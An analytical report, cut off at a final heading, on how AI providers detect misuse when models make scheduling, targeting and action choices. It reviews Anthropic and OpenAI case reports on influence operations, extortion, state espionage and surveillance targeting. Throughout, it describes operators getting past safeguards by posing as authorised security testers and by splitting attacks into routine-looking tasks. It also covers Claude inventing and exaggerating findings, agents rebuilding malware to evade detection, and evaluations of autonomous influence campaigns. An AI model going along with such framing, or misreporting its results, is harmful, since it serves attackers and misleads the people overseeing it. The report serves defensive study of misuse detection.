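# Detecting misuse when an AI model supplies decisions rather than content

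## What it means for a model to supply decisions

A large language model is a program, trained on very large amounts of text, that answers requests in prose, code or structured data. Companies such as Anthropic, which makes Claude, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, run their models on servers they control and sell access over the internet. Such a company, called a provider, can see the traffic to its models. Providers forbid some uses, including fraud, covert influence campaigns and the surveillance of dissidents, and they use investigators and automated filters to find customers who break these rules.

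Some people misuse a model by asking it to make decisions. They may ask which of several thousand people to watch more closely, or whether a fake account should react to a post now or in an hour. In the more familiar kind of misuse, the model writes a harmful text, such as a phishing email or a fabricated news story, which the provider can inspect. A decision may be only a single name or number, and to the provider it can look like ordinary scheduling, sorting or planning.

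### Decision output and content output

Content output is a response whose text, code or image is itself what the user wants. Decision output is a response whose value to the user is a choice, such as whether to act, when to act or which target to pick. Either kind can be long or short. A two-page memorandum comparing four candidates is decision output if the user only wants to know whom to pick, while a one-word translation is content output. A workable test is whether the user could discard the wording and still have a choice worth having, in which case the response is decision output.

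Many responses supply both content and decisions. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025) describes an influence operation in which Claude wrote replies for fake accounts and chose whether each account should like, share, comment on or ignore a given post.

Three kinds of decision matter here. Scheduling means deciding when something happens, such as the hour at which an account posts or the delay before it replies. Targeting means deciding whom or what an action affects, such as a voter, a journalist or a server. Action selection means deciding which step comes next, such as whether to like a post or skip it, or whether an intruder should try a stolen password on another machine. One short answer can contain more than one kind. They are worth separating because each has its own legitimate uses. Marketing departments schedule posts, sales teams rank people by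 how likely they are to respond, and almost all office automation involves choosing a next step. Legitimate use that involves the same request to the model as abusive use is called matched benign use, and it is the main reason this kind of abuse is hard to detect.

### Who makes the choice

A model can make a decision each time it is called, or it can advise a person who decides. It can also write decision software, which is a program that then ranks, schedules or selects without calling the provider's model.

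When the model decides at each call, the customer's software sends a request, reads the answer and acts on it without human involvement. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an account that fed Claude about 25 social media posts at a time. Anthropic linked the account to the surveillance vendor S2T Unlocking Cyberspace. For each batch, Claude returned each poster's location, demographic group and political leaning, with confidence ratings. Such a label becomes a decision when the software acts on it, for example by putting everyone in a category on a watch list. Because this kind of operation has to keep calling the model, the provider has many chances to notice it and can stop the decisions by closing the account.

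When a model only gives advice, the provider has less evidence of what was done. In another case from the same report, an operator working in Chinese was trying to recruit informants in Syria who had access to Uyghur armed units. Claude scored the candidates for approachability and advised the operator during conversations with them. The operator could still ignore the scores, so a provider that sees such a recommendation can only infer from later messages whether anyone followed it.

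When someone uses a model to build decision software, the provider may see the code but none of the decisions the software makes. Anthropic found that a consultant, probably based in Bamako, had used Claude to engineer a surveillance platform called Lakana 360 for Mali's state intelligence service. The platform monitors roughly 25 million SIM cards, keeps watch lists of individuals and infers clandestine meetings. It runs on the service's own premises, with locally installed models. Anthropic banned the consultant, which ended the engineering help but did not affect the finished platform. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes a more modest request of the same type. A group of accounts that mostly wanted comments and images also asked for code to automate logins and manage interactions across several social networks.

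Real operations mix these roles, and people tend to make the large choices themselves. The cyber cases Anthropic reviewed ranged from conversational help, through operations in which a human made each targeting decision, to groups of agents that worked against several victims for hours or days with little supervision. Even so, humans stayed heavily involved in selecting targets, reviewing results and monetizing the findings. So "the model decides" will usually mean that it makes many small choices within a large one that a person has already made. Anthropic caught these cases and selected them as the most notable, so they are a poor guide to how common each arrangement is.

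### What passes through the provider

A request to a model often begins with a system prompt, which contains standing instructions from the operator (the customer who builds a product or pipeline on the model). The messages follow, containing the user's input and the model's earlier replies. The provider also has account data such as registration details, payment, network address, and the volume and timing of requests.

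When a customer uses a model to take actions as well as talk, the traffic includes tool calls, which are structured requests by the model to run a function, such as sending a message or querying a database. Anthropic's developer documentation page *How tool use works* describes the sequence. The developer first specifies which functions exist and what inputs they take. The model replies with the name of a function and a set of arguments. In the most common arrangement, the developer's own code then runs the function and sends back the result, and the model either makes another call or finishes. A model that runs in this loop is called an agent, and the ordered record of its messages, tool calls and tool results is called a trajectory.

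Two details in that documentation matter for monitoring. First, the model receives only a function's description and the result the developer chooses to return, not the code behind it. A function named "schedule_action" might publish to a shop's own page or to a hundred fake profiles, and the call would look the same. The exceptions are a few functions, including web search, that Anthropic runs on its own servers. Second, the documentation advises programmers to use a tool call for any decision they would otherwise write code to extract from the model's prose. A well-engineered decision pipeline, whether its purpose is legitimate or not, will therefore tend to produce short structured records with very little natural language.

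The provider does not ordinarily learn who owns the accounts that a pipeline steers, or whether the people on the other side know what they are dealing with, unless the customer includes that information in the traffic. Anthropic investigated a network of more than 20 dating apps that advertised their service as fully human while Claude played over 4,700 invented people. The system prompt read like one for an ordinary roleplay product, and no single exchange revealed the deception or the charges. The provider also cannot see what happens afterwards. Anthropic says that it can no longer see an influence operation once it goes live, and then depends on open-source research and data from other companies. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) similarly reports that the company could not verify a malware developer's activity elsewhere. Under zero data retention, the provider does not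 keep prompts and responses after processing them, so a later investigation cannot examine even the traffic.

A social network usually encounters an influence operation when its posts are already circulating. Anthropic points out that, as the model provider, it may see the same people earlier, while they are still planning the campaign and choosing targets.

### A constructed example

The following case is invented, and later sections return to it. A program sends a model a persona, a post from a social network and a list of allowed actions. The model returns a short record that contains an action and a delay. In one version, a garden shop runs the program for its three brand accounts. In the other, a mayor has hired a company to make him look popular, and the company runs the program for a hundred fake citizens.

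| | Garden shop | Fake citizens |
|---|---|---|
| Persona in the request | Warm, informal, keen on gardens and local events | The same |
| Post in the request | The mayor's announcement of a newly planted town square | The same |
| Allowed actions | Like, share, comment, ignore | The same |
| Response | Like, in 37 minutes | Like, in 37 minutes |
| Accounts that act on the response | Three, which carry the shop's name | A hundred, which pose as unconnected residents |

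The response both selects an action and schedules it, and the model decides at each call. Everything that makes the right-hand column abusive is in the last row, outside the request and the response.

Counting requests is of limited help in telling misuse from legitimate work. If each user asks the model about 20 posts a day per account, the shop sends 60 requests and the mayor's contractor sends 2,000. A marketing agency that runs one account for each of a hundred small businesses would also send 2,000.

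The resemblance between the two columns is plausible. Anthropic removed an account in Kenya whose user had Claude produce political posts in batches of exactly 50, with instructions to make them look like spontaneous grassroots opinion. The user applied the same template, word for word, to promote retail brands. This case involved content rather than decisions, but the same procedure produced both the political and the commercial work.

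In one respect the example is harder than many real cases, because its author removed the incriminating details from the request. The users Anthropic describes were often careless. Iranian propagandists used foreign phone numbers to hide their identities, but then told Claude their institutions and job titles. Others told the model to play an intelligence analyst working for the Chinese state. A provider that reads such statements can recognise the misuse without subtle inference. It is unclear how common this carelessness is, because providers are most likely to catch careless users, so the published cases probably overrepresent them.

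### The vocabulary of monitoring

The most common monitoring tool is a classifier, a model that scores how likely an input is to break a rule. Anthropic runs classifiers on what users send and on Claude's answers, either before or after the answers reach the user. The provider picks a threshold, and the system flags whatever scores above it.

Two numbers describe how well this works. Recall is the share of abusive cases that the monitor flags. The false-positive rate is the share of legitimate cases that it wrongly flags. Suppose that a test set contains 200 requests from fake-citizen operations and 10,000 from honest shops. A classifier that flags 150 of the former and 100 of the latter has a recall of 75% and a false-positive rate of 1%. Lowering the threshold raises both numbers or leaves them where they were, so either one means little without the other. (How many of the flags turn out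 to be right also depends on how rare the abuse is.)

Monitors also differ in how much information they use. A stateless monitor uses only the current request, so it has to give both columns of the table above the same score. A stateful monitor also uses earlier requests, sessions or accounts, and could detect that one customer has used a hundred personas, all favourable to the same mayor. It can draw on account-level signals, which are evidence from an account's behaviour over time, such as its volume, timing, repeated templates or payment method. This requires linkage, the provider's ability to tell that several sessions or accounts serve the same actor. If the contractor had spread its hundred citizens over fifty unconnected customer accounts, each account would look smaller than the shop's.

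### Actors, behaviour and content

Researchers who study covert propaganda faced a version of this problem before language models were widely used. Camille François's *Actors, Behaviors, Content* (2019) distinguishes three things that can make an online campaign deceptive. The actor may be hiding who they are, as when a military intelligence service poses as a lone hacker. The behaviour may be deceptive, through automated accounts, paid engagement or other ways of making a few people look like many. Or the content itself may be harmful. François observed that public debate in the United States had focused on actors, the technology industry on behaviour, and governments on content. She thought governments had focused on content because it is the part that any user can see and judge.

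Judging behaviour lets a platform act without ruling on whether a post is acceptable. When Facebook removed 200 pages, groups and accounts in the Philippines in March 2019, it said it had acted "based on their behavior, not the content they posted". According to the Brookings Institution, this approach has informed the way many of the largest technology companies tackle disinformation.

Early thinking about language models still focused mostly on content. In *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations*, Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues (2023) considered how the models might change the actors, behaviour and content of influence operations. They expected cheaper propaganda to attract more actors, and messages to become more persuasive and harder to trace because operators would no longer need to paste the same text everywhere. Under behaviour, they expected larger campaigns,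 cheaper testing across platforms and personalised chatbots. Nearly all of these changes involve generated text, which is reasonable because the study was limited to text. They did not list the use of a model to decide that an account should like a post without writing anything.

When a model supplies decisions, reviewers must again rely more on actors and their behaviour to judge misuse. In the constructed example, the model has written nothing that anyone will read, so there is no content to object to. The problem is that the hundred residents do not exist and one paymaster directs them all. OpenAI has moved in this direction for a broader class of "gray zone" requests, which could be innocent or abusive depending on context. It says it looks for patterns in an actor's behaviour and puts less weight on isolated interactions.

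There is also some evidence that the text is not the most important part of a campaign. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) compared AI-written posts from the same batch and found that some drew tens of thousands of views while others drew almost none. The company attributed the gap mainly to the popularity of the accounts that posted them. This evidence comes from only a few operations, and a model can't obtain a popular account just by choosing to use one. Still, if the outcome depends on which account posts, a model that picks the account may contribute more to a campaign than one that writes the text.

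This shift is a problem for the provider because some of the evidence is on the social network. François noted that social platforms know far more about actors and behaviour than any outsider does. An AI company that supplies decisions to the mayor's contractor is partly an outsider in this respect. It has the persona, the post and the words "like, in 37 minutes", but not the records of the hundred accounts and their likes, which the social network holds.

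## Cases in which the model chose and timed actions

In April 2025, Anthropic exposed a real business that closely resembled the mayor's contractor in the constructed example. Anthropic has since published cases in which Claude chose the steps of computer intrusions. In all of these operations, people still made some of the decisions, though not always the same ones.

### Likes and comments for hire

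A business ran more than 100 fake accounts on Facebook and X for clients in several countries, a service that Anthropic called "influence-as-a-service". Claude chose whether each persona should like, share, comment on or ignore a post, based on the client's political aims. It also wrote replies, drafted prompts for image generators and judged the resulting pictures.

According to passages of Anthropic's full report quoted by The Hacker News (2025), the operators kept a structured record for each persona in JSON, a text format that puts data in labelled fields for software to read. They could track and update a persona's attributes, past engagement and political themes across many accounts at once. A model called by software has no access to earlier requests unless the software sends them again. A stored record lets a persona keep the same character from one day to the next and across two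 social networks.

At least four campaigns ran on this framework. Some accounts promoted the United Arab Emirates as a place to do business and criticised European regulation. Others addressed Europeans about energy security or Iranians about cultural identity, backed Albanian figures, or supported politicians and development projects in Kenya. The operators favoured moderate views and cared more about keeping accounts active than about posts spreading widely. They instructed the accounts to answer accusations of being bots with humour or sarcasm.

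Anthropic wrote that Claude decided "when" the accounts would comment, like or share. The word could refer to the hour or to the circumstances. The second reading better fits the company's fuller description, in which Claude chose among four responses to a specific post. The case is therefore good evidence that Claude chose actions but weaker evidence that it scheduled them. For many purposes, a timer works as well as a call to a model and costs less. In two influence operations that Anthropic described in 2026, ordinary software handled the timing. A propagandist in Bangladesh had Claude write fake news in batches, and a separate script queued the resulting videos for YouTube a month ahead. A Turkish company used Claude to build a platform for about a thousand fake X accounts, with code that made each new account look real for a while before using it.

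People still decided whom to work for and which narratives to push. Anthropic says the operator created the personas but also lists persona creation among the uses of Claude, so the work was probably shared. Its public summary does not include the number of Claude's choices that a person checked.

Anthropic's investigators found the operation using classifiers and two methods for finding patterns in large numbers of conversations, Clio and hierarchical summarization. The company credits these tools jointly for four cases, including this one, so it is unclear which of them exposed the operation. Anthropic banned the operator.

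The confirmed effect was modest. The fake accounts engaged with tens of thousands of real ones, but none of their content went viral, and Anthropic reported no measured change in anyone's opinions. Ben Nimmo's Breakout Scale, the usual measure for such campaigns, rates an operation by how many platforms it reaches, whether mainstream media pick it up, and whether it leads to a policy response or a call to violence. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* argues that the scale works poorly when an operation does not need a wide audience. That seems right here, because a hundred accounts that steadily like and reply to posts would get a low rating even if they convinced a few thousand important people that a politician was popular, though this does not show that these accounts convinced anyone.

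### The extortion case of August 2025

A few months later, Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) described a criminal who stole data from organisations and threatened to publish it. The criminal used Claude Code, a tool that lets Claude write and run programs on a user's computer. A file of standing instructions presented the job as authorised security testing and set out preferred methods and a scheme for ranking victims. Anthropic regards the file as a statement of preferences and says Claude still made both tactical and strategic decisions.

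Claude decided which data to copy from the victims' networks. It then analysed the stolen financial records to work out how much to demand from each victim, and wrote ransom notes that mentioned the victim's figures and the regulations it might have broken. It also produced what Anthropic calls "profit plans". A simulated example lists four options: extort the organisation, sell the data, extort individual donors, or start with the organisation and fall back on selling the data. It gives an estimated chance of success for the first option and ends with a recommendation.

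This kind of plan is closer to advice than to a decision, because someone still has to choose an option. Anthropic does not say how often the criminal followed Claude's recommendation, so although Claude calculated the ransoms, it is unclear who set the final amounts.

The criminal supplied the goal and, in Anthropic's simulated summary of a session, the initial access to networks. Scans for vulnerable machines did much to determine the victims. According to OODA Loop, Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, told The Verge that Claude was "executing the operation end-to-end". In November, however, the company wrote that humans had remained "very much in the loop" in the same case. Both descriptions could be true if the criminal gave frequent orders and Claude carried out each one from start to finish, but neither is precise enough to measure Claude's autonomy.

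Anthropic does not explain how it discovered the operation. After banning the accounts, it began developing a classifier for this type of activity and added another detection method, which suggests that its existing filters did not fully cover it.

The harm was more concrete than in the influence case. The operation may have affected at least 17 organisations within a month, including healthcare providers, emergency services and government bodies. The stolen material included patient information and bank details. Anthropic puts the demands at $75,000 to $500,000 in one passage but says in another that some exceeded $500,000. It does not report whether anyone paid.

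### GTG-1002

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected the best-known case of a model running most of an intrusion. The company attributed the campaign to a group that it calls GTG-1002 and believes is sponsored by the Chinese state. The operators entered a target into software they had built, which gave Claude a series of small technical tasks that each looked legitimate in isolation. They told Claude that they worked for security firms and were testing defences.

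Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. Claude decided which parts of a network deserved attention, worked out which stolen credentials opened which systems, and sorted stolen records by their value to an intelligence service. The human operators chose the targets and had to approve the move from surveying a network to breaking in, the use of stolen credentials to reach other systems, and the final selection of data to take and keep.

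Anthropic gives two examples of how the work was split between Claude and the human operator. In one, Claude worked for one to four hours and the operator for two to ten minutes. In the other, the theft of a database, Claude worked for two to six hours and the operator for five to twenty minutes. The operator's share of the working time was therefore between about 1% and 14%.

Working time is a poor measure of control. An operator who spends two minutes approving a break-in has made a larger decision than any Claude made while cataloguing the network. Anthropic based its 80 to 90% estimate on the operation's tempo, request volume and patterns of activity, so it reflects effort rather than the number of decisions.

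It is also unclear how much of the orchestration (choosing and chaining steps) Claude did. Anthropic says Claude broke attacks into tasks for other instances of itself, but also describes separate orchestration logic that tracked the attack and managed the transitions between phases. If that logic was ordinary code, Claude chose steps within a phase while the code and the operators controlled the phases. Klein's account in CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* is compatible with this reading. He said that building the framework was the hardest part and that people did it. After Claude listed the assets it had found, it went no further until a person had reviewed the list. Klein thought the same work would otherwise have needed about ten people, but he called the operation "not fully automatic".

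Anthropic eventually detected the campaign because of its sustained activity, then spent ten days mapping the operation and banned accounts as it identified them. At its peak the campaign made thousands of requests, at several operations per second, which the company took as proof that Claude was working autonomously.

The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. Some coverage confused the two, including CyberScoop's, which said Anthropic had described breaches of at least 30 organisations. Claude exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them. It reported credentials that did not work and presented public information as a discovery, so the operators had to check its results.

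### The dispute over the GTG-1002 report

Security researchers quickly objected that they could verify little of this. Kevin Beaumont complained that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, the traces that help other organisations recognise the same attacker. He added that the techniques were off-the-shelf and that existing defences could detect them. Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research labs and others under information-sharing agreements, but did not want to release them publicly. BleepingComputer asked the company for technical information and received no answer.

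Jen Easterly, a former director of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, gave Anthropic credit for disclosing the attacks but said outsiders still did not know which tasks AI had accelerated, how often people had intervened or how reliable the output had been. Her objection matters more here than Beaumont's. Indicators can help a victim confirm that an intruder got in, but a person and a model using the same tools will leave much the same traces, apart from differences in speed. To learn whether a person or the model chose each step, an investigator would need the prompts and Claude's replies. Klein's answer included no offer to publish them.

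Outsiders can sometimes infer that a model was involved. The Stack contrasts Anthropic's report with one from the security firm Volexity, which had published its indicators a month earlier. Volexity concluded that another group probably used language models, citing the tempo and variety of its campaigns and some nonsensical decisions. Such evidence cannot show precisely how the work was divided between the model and people.

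Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, questioned Anthropic's motives, accusing it of using dubious studies to get open-source models regulated out of existence. Anthropic has an interest in how governments regulate its competitors, and Meta, which had released open models, had an opposing one, but we can't tell from either interest whether the campaign happened as described. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that a Chinese state group would use a closely watched American model when it could have built something in private, and suggested that the group wanted to be seen. That is possible, but the group may simply have wanted the better tool.

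### GTG-20006

In its September 2026 report, Anthropic described GTG-20006, a Russian-speaking operation that had automated much of the routine work of espionage. The company links it to Midnight Blizzard, a Russian state hacking group. The operation asked Claude to help develop its tools, set up its infrastructure, run its phishing and organise hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data.

In one workflow, AI agents kept deciding when to act by monitoring whether security products had begun to detect the actor's malware. When they had, the agents modified and rebuilt the malware until the detections stopped, then staged the new version for use. Scheduled jobs also renewed stolen access tokens and collected files from victims' cloud storage without human involvement. Anthropic does not say whether Claude made any choices in those jobs or whether they simply ran on a timer.

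People stepped in mainly to refine the "skills", reusable instructions that drive a workflow in Claude Code. But elsewhere in the report, Anthropic cites GTG-20006 as its example of an operation where a human made each targeting decision. The two passages are consistent if people chose the victims and had agents maintain the tools. Editing a skill also affects every later action that relies on it, so a count of human messages would understate the human role.

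Anthropic does not explain how it found the operation, but there is outside evidence for part of it. The actor compromised hotel Wi-Fi suppliers to reach particular guests, and Microsoft Threat Intelligence published a report on the same method in July 2026. Anthropic cites only its own investigation for how Claude and the operators divided the work.

Anthropic identified more than 20 targeted organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. The actor took email from at least eight organisations through one platform alone, exported the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone components, and copied more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government authority.

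More automation did not reliably mean more harm. In another case from the report, AI agents did nearly all the work when a criminal affiliate copied more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 companies' systems in about 34 hours. But Anthropic says a human directed every step in several of the most serious compromises. Automation makes an operation cheaper and lets it reach more victims, but the severity of each breach depends largely on what the victim had to lose.

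In some of OpenAI's cases, the operators delegated much less to the model. In one of the two Chinese-origin influence campaigns that OpenAI exposed in June 2026, the operators asked ChatGPT to write or edit work reports that discussed backup accounts, interactions between accounts, and the testing of topics and audiences. The model may therefore have contributed to the strategy, but OpenAI does not describe ChatGPT choosing an account's next action. Most of the posts OpenAI found drew little or no engagement.

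### Whether a model can run an influence campaign unaided

None of these cases shows what a model could do on its own. Anthropic tests this before releasing a model and reports the results in a system card, a document on the model's abilities and risks. In the test, the model runs a campaign for several weeks on simulated social networks, with tools for obtaining accounts, posting and tracking results. The simulation bans accounts and limits activity, as a real platform might, so the model has to adapt. The model's task is to depress turnout for a candidate in one scenario and to inflame divisions between demographic groups in the other.

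To measure raw ability, Anthropic uses a "helpful-only" version of each model, with reduced training against harmful requests. It runs each scenario eight times at each of three levels of difficulty. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards, gives these median scores out of 32 at the hardest level:

| Helpful-only model | Voter suppression | Domestic polarisation |
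|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 29.5 | 28.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 23.5 | 26.0 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 24.0 | 23.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 18.5 | 22.0 |

Progress has been fast. *Agentic Influence Campaigns*, an unofficial summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model met 59.5% of the success criteria in the first scenario and 42.1% in the second. Anthropic later changed the test, so these percentages are not comparable with the scores in the table. Anthropic judged that Mythos Preview needed substantial human direction for most operational steps and could not manage a network of personas effectively by itself. In its system card for Opus 5, Anthropic still placed the helpful-only model "well below" the ability to run an autonomous operation.

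Mythos 5.1 scored in the range that Anthropic associates with Tier 2, its higher threshold for manipulation. A model reaches Tier 2 if it can run a deceptive operation from start to finish with less than 10% human oversight, and can also build relationships, exploit trust and change people's beliefs over the long term without their noticing. Anthropic called the result inconclusive for two reasons. The model scored close to the maximum, so the test no longer distinguishes well between ability levels near the threshold. The campaign's targets were also other instances of Claude, so the test doesn't show whether real people would trust the personas or change their minds.

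The fully trained versions refused both scenarios. This is reassuring about users who state their purpose openly, but the test's tasks obviously violated Anthropic's rules. The influence business asked whether one persona should like one post, and GTG-1002 split its attack into tasks that looked routine. A refusal to suppress votes is weak evidence of how a model will respond to requests like those.

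Researchers outside the large companies have also simulated complete campaigns. Olejnik, in *How we built and ran the first fully autonomous information operation*, describes the system behind the paper *IO Factory* (2026). People set the goal and the limits, and an AI manager and AI operators then chose every action. Each operator used one model call to select an action and a separate call to write text if the action required it. A provider serving such a system would therefore receive some requests that contained a decision but no propaganda.

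Compared with runs without a campaign, the campaigns increased simulated users' support for eating insects and their trust in Russia, and reduced their trust in public institutions. But the main experiments put 1,000 AI operators into a population of 10,000, and a real campaign is unlikely to control a tenth of a social network's accounts. The results are therefore better evidence that models can sustain a campaign than that the campaign would persuade anyone.

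*Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents* (2025) reports another simulation, in which agents coordinated an influence operation without human intervention. Agents given minimal information about their peers coordinated nearly as strongly as agents that could discuss strategy. If this holds outside the simulation, investigators may not find an explicit plan in the messages between agents.

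### How much the case reports can prove

Nearly everything known about the real operations comes from Anthropic, whose model the operators used. In April 2025, Anthropic called its cases representative of broader patterns in its monitoring, but in September 2026 it said they were not typical misuse. The later description is more plausible, given how the company selects its cases. Anthropic also suggested that GTG-1002 probably reflected behaviour across other companies' leading models, though it acknowledged that it could see only the use of Claude.

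The published cases are an incomplete record, because some operators avoid detection and others run models on their own machines, where no provider can monitor their use. OpenAI says that China's strategy for covert online operations emphasises locally deployed Chinese models. Olejnik's main experiments also used a model that anyone can download.

The published cases may give an exaggerated picture of the model's independence, though this is hard to establish. Anthropic detected GTG-1002 because the attack was sustained, and automation makes an attack easier to sustain, so highly autonomous operations may be more likely to appear in reports. A slow pipeline that requests one neutral choice at a time from the model might be just as autonomous and go unnoticed.

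The reports are still valuable. Anthropic included details that make its product look bad, such as Claude's invented findings, and a few cases have outside support. For example, an investigative group's tip led Anthropic to a Russian propaganda operation in the Central African Republic. Anthropic also published indicators for many of its cases in its September 2026 report, which partly answers Beaumont's complaint.

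A model's decisions are harder to verify than its text. Anthropic found a post by Sputnik Africa, a Russian state outlet, that matched Claude's output exactly, and anyone with both texts could repeat the comparison. A like on social media has no wording to match, so to confirm that Claude chose it, an investigator would have to compare Anthropic's record of Claude's answer with the social network's record of the click.

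## Cases in which the model chose targets

Targeting mostly means reducing a large body of material to a few names or places. A model can do this by sorting people into categories, scoring them or ranking them. A police office that wants a watch list may need only one answer, while an influence operation has to keep deciding what its accounts will do next. In its September 2026 report, Anthropic describes at least eight targeting operations. In four of them Claude did some of the sorting or scoring itself, in one it advised on military targets, and in three it wrote software that could pick targets without it. Several of the operators used Claude in more than one of these ways.

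### Sorting and scoring people

Two linked units that Anthropic ties to Iran's paramilitary and domestic security agencies (GTG-34007) ran 16 Claude accounts. One unit had seven departments, had offices across Iran's provinces, and claimed to have profiled 6,388 Iranians in one year. It ran a network analysis of 155,216 tweets, which yielded 39 opposition and diaspora accounts. Such an analysis treats accounts as points and the contacts between them as links, then looks for clusters and unusually well-connected accounts.

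It is unclear how much of the selection Claude did. Anthropic writes in one passage that the unit used Claude to analyse the posts and selected 39 accounts to monitor, but in another that a "social-network-analysis pipeline" identified them. Claude certainly read many posts, because the unit asked it to assess opposition sentiment, but a program may have calculated which accounts mattered. Both units logged what they collected in a shared system called Arman, where each person's file contained a national identity number, beliefs, criminal record, social media accounts and an "action" tab.

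Claude's part is clearer in the S2T case (GTG-54009), where it labelled posts in batches of about 25, using a scheme with six demographic groups: urban, clerical, military, youth, diaspora and rural. The platform also divided users abroad into supporters and opponents of the government, and produced Arabic briefings that broke sentiment down by Gulf nationality and recommended counternarratives. Anthropic banned the account in June 2026, while the platform was still a pilot. The report on the case also mentions a synthetic training corpus and a classifier belonging to the operator. If the operator meant to train that classifier on Claude's output, the platform might later have sorted people without Claude.

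In the Uyghur recruitment case (GTG-14010), the operator used separate tools to extract messages from more than 100 WhatsApp groups and dozens of Telegram channels. Claude turned the messages into structured profiles, identifying people who were short of money, separated from their families or disillusioned, or who had relatives in Xinjiang, the Uyghurs' home region in China. It then scored the candidates for approachability. Anthropic points out that relatives in Xinjiang give leverage only to someone who can coordinate with China's domestic security services.

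The fourth case, GTG-14021, covers three Chinese operations in "stability maintenance", the party-state's term for suppressing unrest and dissent. In one, Claude produced guidance that named ten private citizens for "control" and assigned them to categories, including stopping people from filing petitions, summoning them for coercive talks, and closely monitoring their movements and communications. In one passage Anthropic writes that a police academy student identified the ten, so the user may have supplied the names and Claude only the categories. Assigning the categories would still be a serious decision, because they determine what the police do to each person.

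Anthropic does not report how accurate Claude's labels were in any of these cases. Its paper *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) describes a test of similar abilities, using 200 tasks built from simulated social media. The model had to work out which accounts belonged to the same person and sort people by their interest to an investigator. A typical task contained about 37,000 words, which would take a human analyst about two and a half hours to read, before any analysis. Claude Mythos Preview finished its assessment in about 11 minutes. The simulated posts were somewhat repetitive and unnatural, so the test is better for comparing models than for predicting their accuracy on real people. An operator may tolerate more errors than a researcher would, because most of the harm from a wrong label falls on the person labeled.

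### Advice on military targets

An Iran-linked account (GTG-30005) used Claude to turn public information into recommendations for targeting US naval forces. With Claude's help, the operator built a program that compiled "targeting handbooks". The material included a roster of US personnel drawn from the captions of military photographs, the identifiers that ships and aircraft broadcast, and a list of websites that exposed naval movements. The operator also had Claude catalogue known weaknesses in shipboard communications equipment.

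All of this was available to anyone, so Claude's contribution was to select and arrange it. Anthropic does not reproduce the recommendations or report that anyone acted on the handbooks. It is unclear whether Claude ranked particular ships or only described which ones were exposed. Ship positions go out of date quickly, so a user would have to keep updating the advice. The program could probably gather new data without Claude, but someone or something would still have to interpret it.

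### Software that ranks targets

A defence researcher in China had Claude build about 16 software modules for electronic warfare, which includes jamming and deceiving an opponent's radar and communications (GTG-17002). The software estimated how well jamming would work against radars, missile sites, command posts and communications nodes. It then ranked these targets by value and vulnerability and assigned jamming flights to them over campaigns lasting several days.

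The Turkish company that ran about a thousand fake X accounts also built the Malaysian platform (GTG-84005), with Claude's help. The platform used census data and millions of voter records to profile voters in all 222 parliamentary constituencies, focusing on divisions over race, religion and royalty. The software helped select which voters to address, but a person chose which social media targets would get artificial views, and how many, through a separate control. Anthropic saw a request for a million views on the prime minister's account.

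Mali's Lakana 360 platform (GTG-50027) applies its targeting rules to an entire country. It keeps watch lists, recognises a person's voice across different SIM cards, flags people who use encryption or a VPN (a service that hides a user's network address), and matches individuals against the national biometric registry. A language model in the platform writes an intelligence dossier on any phone number an officer enters. Malian law requires a court order for some of these records, but a consultant had Claude remove the warrant requirement from the dossier component. Once someone writes a rule such as "flag everyone who uses a VPN", the program can apply it to every SIM card it monitors.

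### Legitimate twins

Each of these requests resembles one that a legitimate user might make, and the table includes an invented example of each legitimate request. Anthropic seldom explains what first drew its attention to an operation, so the last column gives the evidence from its account that best distinguishes the operation from the legitimate example.

| Operation | Legitimate twin | What gave the operation away |
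|---|---|---|
| Iranian opposition accounts (GTG-34007) | An academic study of the most influential accounts in a public debate | Work on Arman's case files, and tasks from senior officials |
| S2T platform (GTG-54009) | Market research that sorts posts by region, age group and opinion | Briefings styled as government documents, and a close match with a leaked S2T brochure |
| Uyghur contacts (GTG-14010) | A charity that looks for refugees in financial trouble so that it can help them | Interest in relatives in Xinjiang, and scripts for recruiting informants |
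| Ten citizens (GTG-14021) | A complaints office that sorts petitioners by the follow-up they need | The vocabulary of "stability maintenance" and "control" |
| US naval forces (GTG-30005) | A shipping analyst who follows vessels through public data | "Targeting handbooks" and a roster of military personnel |
| Air-defence suppression (GTG-17002) | A logistics planner who assigns a few vehicles to many sites | Twelve default targets in Taiwan, and links to Chinese military research |
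| Malaysian voters (GTG-84005) | A political scientist who compares constituencies using census data | Controls for artificial views, and fabricated dossiers |
| Lakana 360 (GTG-50027) | A phone company that looks for fraudsters who use many SIM cards | Removal of the warrant requirement |

In some cases, the model's answer alone is strong evidence of misuse, as with a list of citizens to stop from petitioning. But a university could also compile a list of 39 influential accounts, and market researchers commonly use labels such as "youth" or "diaspora". To recognise the Iranian and S2T operations, a provider would need to see what else the same users were doing.

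Anthropic partly explains how it found two of the operations. Its internal detections identified the Malaysian account. It found the electronic warfare project while investigating suspected weapons development, then used account metadata and flagged content to link the user to Chinese research institutions, including the military's Academy of Military Sciences. In the "stability maintenance" case, two of the three operations shared an exit point on a commercial VPN, but Anthropic does not say that this led to their discovery. The cases therefore provide little evidence of how often neutral-looking sorting goes unnoticed.

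### What Claude refused

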